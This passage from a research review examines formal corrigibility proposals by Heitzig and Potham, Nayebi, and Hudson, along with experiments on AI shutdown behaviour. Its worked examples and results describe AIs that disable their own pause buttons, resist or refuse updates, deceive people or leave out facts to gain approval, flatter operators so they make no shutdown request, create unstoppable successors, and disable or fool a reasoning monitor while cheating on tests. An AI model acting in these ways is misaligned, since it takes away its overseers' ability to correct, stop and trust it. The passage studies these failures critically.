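C = γ_h^k p / (1 − γ_h^k q)

With γ_h at 0.99 and ζ at 2, the results are:

| Answers needed | Chance that the AI eventually does the right thing | C | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The AI therefore asks back once and then obeys. It can't go on asking forever, because the person would never get A or B. The 2025 calculation made the AI ask back twice, because it didn't account for the time the first round took.

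The AI also has a reason to tell people how it will respond to them. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham modeled people as expecting the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out. Two unlabeled buttons for A and B then look equally useless, so the person presses one at random and has log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit of power. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit. The 2026 version drops this pessimistic assumption and takes people's expectations from whatever model the designers supply.

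### The pause button

Heitzig and Potham also considered an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. In their numerical example, a person can reach 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and a working button adds one more. With ξ and η at 1, the penalties are:

| Situation | Goals within reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI running, button disabled | 100 | 0.0100 |
| AI running, button enabled | 101 | 0.0099 |
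| AI paused, button enabled | 91 | 0.0110 |

If the AI expects people to keep it paused 5% of the time, the average penalty with a working button is 0.00996, so it leaves the button enabled. At 20%, the average is 0.01012, so it disables the button. The threshold is about 9%, and it would be lower for a more helpful AI. If people could reach 200 goals with the AI and still only 90 without it, it would disable the button once it expected them to keep it paused more than about 0.4% of the time.

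This is a clear counterexample if we treat the objective as a definition of corrigibility, since the AI removes the button when people are most likely to want it. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behavior is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases total human power. But the AI estimates that increase itself, so an AI that wrongly believed it was helping people would also disable the button, and they would have no way to pause it and fix the mistake.

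Whether the AI leaves the button enabled also depends on how the designers count goals. In the table, using the button is one more goal alongside the other 100. If people could instead combine each of those 100 goals with wanting the AI paused or running, a working button would nearly double the total, and the AI would leave it enabled however often people used it.

The AI has less reason to enable a button that destroys it, because the effect is permanent. In the 2025 calculations, the AI disabled this button if people had a 1% chance of pressing it at each step, even if they hardly needed the AI. If the chance was 0.1%, the AI enabled the button only if people could still reach about 92 of their 100 goals without the AI.

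### False beliefs and spare switches

The objective can also reward deception. In one of the 2025 examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a 33% chance and the other has a 100% chance. If neither does, each has a 17% chance. If they predict each other correctly, only one cooperates. But if the AI convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both will. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, accurate beliefs give a penalty of 1 + 9 = 10 and the false ones give about 3.6, so the AI deceives them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts, which would discourage this kind of lie.

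The AI may also gain power without seeking it. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each with three switches that people can understand and seven that only the AI can. It hands over the three and opens the next box immediately, because handing over switches that people can't use would waste time. After ten boxes, people have 30 switches and the AI has 70.

The formula may also make an AI protective. If the AI could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma, it would weigh the extra option against the risk of losing all the others. For a person with 100 reachable goals, it would provide the pill only if it thought the chance that they would take it at each step was below about one in a million. This may be reasonable for a coma pill, but the same calculation would apply to anything else that might take away people's future options, regardless of what they had asked for.

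### What replaces the subtraction

Unlike Harms's formula, neither version subtracts what people could achieve under other values. The minus signs in P and L turn penalties into scores, and lowering anyone's ability to reach a goal always lowers the result. An AI that ruined Queen Alice's kitchen whenever she sincerely ordered something would score 0 bits, because a ruined kitchen would be the only goal she could reach. An AI that obeyed her would score 1.58 bits, because she could reach three goals.

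An optional extension in the 2026 version does put a minus sign in front of human power. To keep people from depending too much on the AI, designers could have the AI plan for the possibility that it will become corrupted and try to minimize human power. A second sign change is supposed to restore the right value when the uncorrupted AI makes its plans. Harms's warning about minus signs applies here, because a programming error in either sign could be disastrous.

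Because the objective subtracts nothing, it relies on its model of human behavior and its list of possible goals. If the model counts facial expressions as behavior, servants who read Alice's face and ignored her orders would score as high as servants who obeyed. Harms had added his safeguard to prevent this. And since the sum covers every possible goal, changing Alice's actual goal doesn't affect her power. The objective therefore gives the AI no direct reason to brainwash her, but it doesn't penalize brainwashing either.

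The list of goals is easy to distort. If it contained 50 versions of "the vase stands here" and one of "I am healthy," the AI would value people's control over the vase far more than their control over their health. Heitzig and Potham discuss making every possible state of the world a goal instead of writing a list. The number of goals would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world, and they acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking." They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

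In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) report that a robot maximizing this kind of power can game the choice of goals. They leave the details and a possible repair to another manuscript, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

Heitzig and Potham show why counting goals is better than counting effects. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. One interface lets them flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals, and another lets them reach whichever goal they want. The older empowerment measure gives the first interface 9 bits and the second 3.7. Counting goals ranks the second interface higher, because the person can reach all four goals with it and none with the first. It also detects an interface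 that consistently delivers the wrong result, which Turner's measure in bits did not.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham include everyone in the sum because an AI that empowers only its user may take power from other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this with the older empowerment measure, on five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random:

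| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since it already assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment.

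They then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the selfish version had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

These experiments support Heitzig and Potham's decision to count everyone, but they don't test the objective itself, which measures power differently and gives extra weight to people who have little of it. That weight protects only the people the AI includes in its calculation. Yang and colleagues note that even their simple sum becomes impractical with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. Heitzig and Potham's AI would also need to know how each person would behave for every goal they might have.

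## Ranked safety scores and goals rewritten to accept updates (Nayebi and Hudson, 2025)

Heitzig and Potham's AI disables its pause button whenever it calculates that people will have more options without it. Any formula that adds safety and usefulness can allow a trade like this. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University tries to prevent such trades by ranking five scores in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto keeps the designers' original goal but changes how the AI earns reward for pursuing it, so that it gains nothing by blocking a correction.

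### Five scores in order

Nayebi uses separate scores because of the proof that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements. In that proof, the AI can take an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any honest reward. If honest rewards are at most 1 per step, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, honest work is worth at most 10 in total, while tampering for a constant reward of 2.1 is worth 21.

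The main design is for a game with one round. The AI has an action in mind and can wait for a person to approve it, disable the off-switch and act at once, or switch itself off. It can also send the person a message. Each of them sees only part of the situation. The AI gets these scores:

1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** 0 if the AI leaves the chance that the off-switch works unchanged, and otherwise minus the size of the change.
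3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything the AI says is true of the situation and its own observations, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** minus the average change in a set of auxiliary quantities, such as whether the power supply still works. This is a version of Attainable Utility Preservation and runs from −1 to 0.
5. **Task reward:** any number from −B to B.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights that fall from α₁ to α₅. To enforce the order, the weights must also satisfy

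α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest impact penalty the AI can incur, apart from zero.

Suppose the task reward runs from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and c is 0.1. The third condition then requires α₄ to be above 200. Weights of 340, 300, 220, 210 and 1 meet all the conditions:

| What the AI does | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
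| Waits honestly, and the task goes as badly as possible | 340 | 0 | 220 | 0 | −10 | 550 |
| Waits honestly, has the smallest side effect, and the task goes perfectly | 340 | 0 | 220 | −21 | 10 | 549 |
| Waits but lies, and the task goes perfectly | 340 | 0 | −220 | 0 | 10 | 130 |
| Disables the switch and acts, and the task goes perfectly | −340 | −300 | 220 | 0 | 10 | −410 |

The task can never make a difference of more than 20 points, and even the smallest side effect costs 21.

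Nayebi proves in Theorem 1 that, under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no measurable side effects. It pursues the task only once these requirements are met. The theorem assumes a single round, a bounded task reward and scores that are exactly right. It doesn't assume that the person is rational or well informed, so this AI waits even where the AI in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* would disable its switch.

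Much of this follows from the definitions, since waiting earns the AI more points than anything else. The strict order also has some odd results. For example, an AI that waits, lies, does the maximum collateral damage and fails at its task scores −100, while an honest AI that discovers a dangerous fault in itself and switches itself off scores at most −110.

The order can also make the AI too cautious to be useful, as the second row of the table shows. In a revised version, Nayebi suggests ignoring impact below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the second policy would score 570 and win.

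The revision also changes the baseline for the switch score. The first version compared the AI's prediction with the world before the AI acted. Suppose a technician is about to repair a faulty switch, raising the chance that it works from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the first version, the AI would lose 0.3 × 300 = 90 points for letting the repair go ahead. The new baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing for one step, so the technician's repair no longer counts against it. But the AI would still lose 90 points for making the same repair itself. Nayebi presents the two-sided penalty as a safeguard, because an AI that only has to preserve access to the switch has no reason to accumulate options.

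### Many rounds and imperfect learning

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that shutdown commands need strict priority over every other task. It uses preferences under which no amount of a lower-ranked good can add up to a higher-ranked one. Nayebi imitates this with ordinary numerical weights, which works in a single round because the task reward is limited, but the reward can add up over many rounds. In the example, disabling the switch and acting lowers the first two scores by 980 points. If doing so once raised the task reward from −10 to 10 in every round, the AI's total score would be higher within 50 rounds.

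Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds by requiring the AI to care little about the future. The AI must lose more from a violation now than it could gain in all later rounds. Nayebi calculates that designers can ensure this by adjusting the weights if each round counts for less than a third of the one before, and in some cases the limit is lower. Even a third seems too high, because the calculation raises one weight at a time. The impact weight has to stay below the three weights ranked above it, and raising those also increases what the AI could gain in later rounds. By my calculation, all the conditions can hold together only if each round counts for less than an eleventh of the one before. For Holtman's factory agent, each round counted for 90% of the one before. For more patient AIs, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards, but doesn't show how to do this without also narrowing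 the gaps between them.

A real AI would have to learn the scores, and its planning would be imperfect. For one round, Nayebi proves that

chance of a violation ≤ (planning error + 4 × learning error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The three Δs are the least the AI can lose by failing to wait, lying or having a side effect. In the example they are 10, 210 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most about 5.5%. If the learning error is 0.25, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing, even though 0.25 is small compared with the totals in the example, which are in the hundreds.

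The learning error here is the largest error across all possible situations. Nayebi summarizes the result in terms of mean-squared error, an average that can be small even when a few errors are very large. An AI that searches for high scores is likely to find those errors. Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data and generalizing from it, but ordinary training doesn't usually provide a guarantee that covers every situation.

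The limit also gets much weaker as the number of rounds grows. If each round counts for 5% as much as the one before, the limit for ten rounds includes a factor of about 540 billion, compared with 1 for a single round. Later rounds hardly affect the AI's total, so even a tiny planning error can allow a serious violation in one of them. If there are no errors, the chance of a violation is zero.

Theorem 3 gives two further guarantees, but neither offers much protection. The first concerns a meter that runs from 0 (people have full control) to 1 (they have lost it). Even if the AI commits no violations, the theorem allows up to a 95% chance that the meter reaches 1 within ten rounds. The second guarantee is that people will be better off than if they had shut the AI down immediately. Under Nayebi's definitions, this holds only if the task goes as well as possible in every safe round, and even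 then there is no margin for error.

### What the five scores assume

The truthfulness score penalizes lies but not true statements that leave out important facts. Among the truthful messages with the lowest impact, the AI sends the one with the highest expected task reward. Suppose it needs a person's approval for a project, and the task reward is 5 for approval and 0 for rejection. If it says that nine out of ten similar projects succeeded, the person approves 90% of the time. If it adds that the tenth destroyed a laboratory, they approve 40% of the time. The expected reward is 4.5 for the first message and 2 for the second, so the AI doesn't mention the destroyed laboratory. Such omissions are harmless only if the task reward perfectly matches what people want.

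Nayebi replies that the impact score blocks truthful statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. The score helps if its auxiliary quantities reflect the harm. But it doesn't stop an AI from misleading people into approving something reversible that they would have refused, or something whose harm nobody thought to measure.

The result for delegation depends even more on definition, because the theorem defines creating another AI so that the new one inherits all five scores. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites the scores, no program can always determine whether the modified AI will ever violate corrigibility. This is because, for any computer program, one could build an AI that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether programs stop.

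Nayebi offers a test of whether an AI is safe over a limited number of steps. The test simulates the AI repeatedly and counts it as safe if the estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter. The formal definition of safety requires that chance to be zero, but an AI that misbehaved 10% of the time would usually pass the test, given enough runs.

In the first version of the paper, Nayebi suggested ways to measure each score in a language model. Designers could measure deference by the probability that the model stops writing, and truthfulness by its accuracy on factual questions. Both measures are a long way from what the theorem requires, since a model can answer trivia correctly and still mislead the person supervising it. By November 2025, Nayebi was calling the work the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game instead of the first implementable framework, and wrote in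 the revised paper that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Rewarding the AI as if it had refused

Hudson gives the AI the ability to refuse an update, then removes its reason to use it. An update is any change to its goal, including a shutdown, that people send through a designated channel such as a particular button. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. The rewards are

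R(action, refusing) = Q(action, refusing)

R(action, accepting) = Q(action, refusing) + δ

Q is the total reward the AI predicts it would earn under its original goal if it took the action and refused any updates, and δ is a small bonus. The AI maximizes R for the current step only, but it can still carry out long plans because Q includes their later results.

Suppose an AI earns 10 for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request half the time. A short detour, which costs 1 point, takes the AI past a button that disables the tile. It could also go back over the tile until it gets a request, which costs 2 points. With δ at 0.5, the values are:

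| Route | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disables the tile first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Goes back until it gets a request | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.5 |

Under the original goal, the AI takes the direct route and refuses. If it had no way to refuse, it would disable the tile, since 9 is more than 5. If it earned 20 for every shutdown it accepted, it would go back until it got one. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts. Disabling the tile loses a point and gains nothing, because Q is already calculated as if no request will stop the AI. Causing a request gains nothing either, because the AI gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update whether or not one arrives.

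Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the AI's best actions would stay the same even if updates through the designated channels were certain to have no effect. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation produces such a goal from any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. If the results of an action also don't depend on which goal the AI has, then until the first request the AI does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal when updates have no effect. The new goal also lets people interrupt an action partway through.

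Unlike tailcalled's AI, this one doesn't need a false belief about people, because it can actually refuse. But to keep its predictions accurate, it has to refuse some updates during training. Hudson suggests lowering the rate of refusal as training continues, and repeating a request would also help. If the AI had an independent 10% chance of refusing each request, it would refuse three in a row only 0.1% of the time.

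### A narrower definition of corrigibility

The theorem covers less than the 2015 conditions, and *Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson, 2024) defends this choice. Of the five requirements for a shutdown button, Hudson counts only the second as corrigibility, which is that an AI not try to prevent shutdown. Shutdown on request follows from that requirement once the channels exist. Hudson considers the ban on causing shutdown a matter of usefulness, and thinks it goes too far because people may want an AI to ask them to switch it off. Thorstad later dropped the ban for much the same reason.

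The most controversial omission is the requirement that an AI not create incorrigible successors. Hudson agrees that creating them would be disastrous, but says the same of diverting an asteroid toward Earth or starting a nuclear war. All three are failures of safe exploration, which designers could address by making the original goal favor reversible, low-impact results. Resistance to shutdown needs its own solution because a simple ranking of final outcomes can't express the preference people want the AI to have.

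Harms objected that Hudson's list left out the 2015 condition against manipulating or deceiving programmers. Hudson replied that manipulation also falls under safe exploration, because its effects would be drastic and permanent. The next question was how anyone could look at the universe in 100 years and tell whether a person had been manipulated in 2032. Hudson admitted that researchers don't yet have the right tools to make an AI's actions reversible and low-impact, but hoped such tools could prevent manipulation long enough to produce a fully aligned AI.

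Harms also doubted that the dividing line was useful, because it is easy to train an AI to stay five squares away from a flag even though its final position doesn't show whether it did. Hudson replied that designers can list all the forbidden paths in a small grid but can't list every form of manipulation. This is a good reason to treat manipulation as difficult, but it also counts against leaving manipulation to the original goal, because designers would still have to describe it there.

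Another reader expected that an AI learning what people want would treat a shutdown request as evidence and obey it, much as Thorstad later argued. Hudson answered that this works only if the AI already considers the right goal possible. Otherwise, every goal it does consider gives it a reason to resist having the right one added. The reader compared the process to science, which makes progress without starting from the true theory. Hudson thought this missed the main difficulty, because scientific theories don't resist improvement.

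### When blocking an update still pays

The transformation leaves the AI worse off if it sacrifices points to prevent an update. It doesn't penalize preventing one without a sacrifice, so Hudson says designers should make sure that the AI always loses something by interfering with the channels. Hudson acknowledges that the AI may also prevent updates as a side effect of something it does for other reasons. Suppose that flattering its operators earns the AI an extra 0.2 points and makes them trust it too much to request a shutdown. The direct route is then worth 10.7 with flattery and 10.5 without it. The AI therefore flatters them and they send no shutdown requests, although it would still accept one. Carey and Everitt's flattering chatbot defeated two forms of indifference in the same way.

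A more serious problem arises if people react to a refusal. Suppose that when the AI refuses a request, its operators cut the power 30% of the time. The AI would never refuse, but Q is calculated as if it would. The direct route is then worth only 8.5 under refusal, or 9 with the bonus, while disabling the tile is still worth 9.5. So the AI disables the tile to avoid a power cut that would never happen. Holtman's factory agent lobbied for a similar reason.

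Hudson's theorem still holds in this case because it depends on the narrow definition. The AI would disable the tile even if requests had no effect, so its goal still counts as corrigible. In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025), Hudson notes that an AI will still have a reason to resist updates through undesignated channels, such as someone cutting the power, and hopes that people will try the proper channels first. But in the imagined future used to calculate Q, people have already tried them. Hudson also suggests calculating Q on the assumption that the refusal succeeds. This handles refusals that fail, but it doesn't address what people do after a successful one.

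### Successors

The basic transformation doesn't prevent the AI from creating an unstoppable successor if that would help with its task. An extended version lets the AI refuse updates to any AI it creates, and to any that those create in turn. Suppose a helper would be worth 12 if nobody could shut it down, but only 7 if people could. If the AI calculates the stoppable helper's value as if it could refuse the shutdown, that helper might be worth 11.5. A penalty larger than any possible gain then removes the remaining reason to build the unstoppable one.

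This works only if designers can identify every action that creates an incorrigible AI. Hudson assumes a known list of such actions, and suggests that for now it could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The list might not cover an AI hiring a company to run an unstoppable agent. Hudson doubts that a complete definition of an agent is possible, but hopes that AI systems can learn the category from examples. A category that is too broad would be safer than one that is too narrow, though it would penalize some useful actions.

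### Training and tests

A reader named Adrià questioned whether a trained AI would behave like the one in the theorem. Hudson assumes that the AI follows causal decision theory, which means it chooses each action based on what that action causes. An AI that treated all its steps as a single decision might give up some reward now for more later, which would undermine the one-step design. Adrià pointed out that language models can follow other decision theories, and that AIs don't necessarily pursue the rewards used to train them. Hudson expected training to favor causal reasoning, and suggested training for it explicitly if necessary, but worried that this might not be robust. Hudson also argued that the rewards would consistently reinforce accepting updates, even in an AI that wasn't pursuing a goal.

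In Hudson's first experiment, small neural networks had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal, but only one was a designated channel. The intended behavior was to disable the other tile, leave the designated one working and accept its signal. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the results for the designated one were:

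| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted nearly every one. It always reached the target when the designated tile was already disabled. The agent with the large reward never learned to go back for another chance at shutdown, although that would have earned it more. The experiment therefore didn't test the transformation against a fully optimized alternative.

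In the second experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe ones. The standard agent refused about 95% of these updates. The transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98%, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent given a large reward for updates did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting 96%, but accepted only 74% when it was scarce. The agent that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided supervised fruit.

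Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before their code ran if it detected this. In two of the three versions, they could disable the monitor. The averages were:

| Prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
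|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests without getting caught | 91.7% | Not possible | 16.2% |
| The same, with a way to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal, with a way to disable the monitor | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Most attempts to disguise reasoning came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, and the monitor caught almost all the cheating anyway. The models still cheated under the third prompt, as Hudson intended, because the transformation isn't meant to improve the original goal.

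But the third prompt told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor." The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% may therefore show only that the models followed a direct instruction. Hudson didn't compare this prompt with one that only told them to leave the monitor on. Unlike the gridworld agents, the models also didn't learn to predict the reward for refusing. Hudson expects that training on the transformed goal would produce more robust behavior than a prompt, but hasn't tested this on language models.
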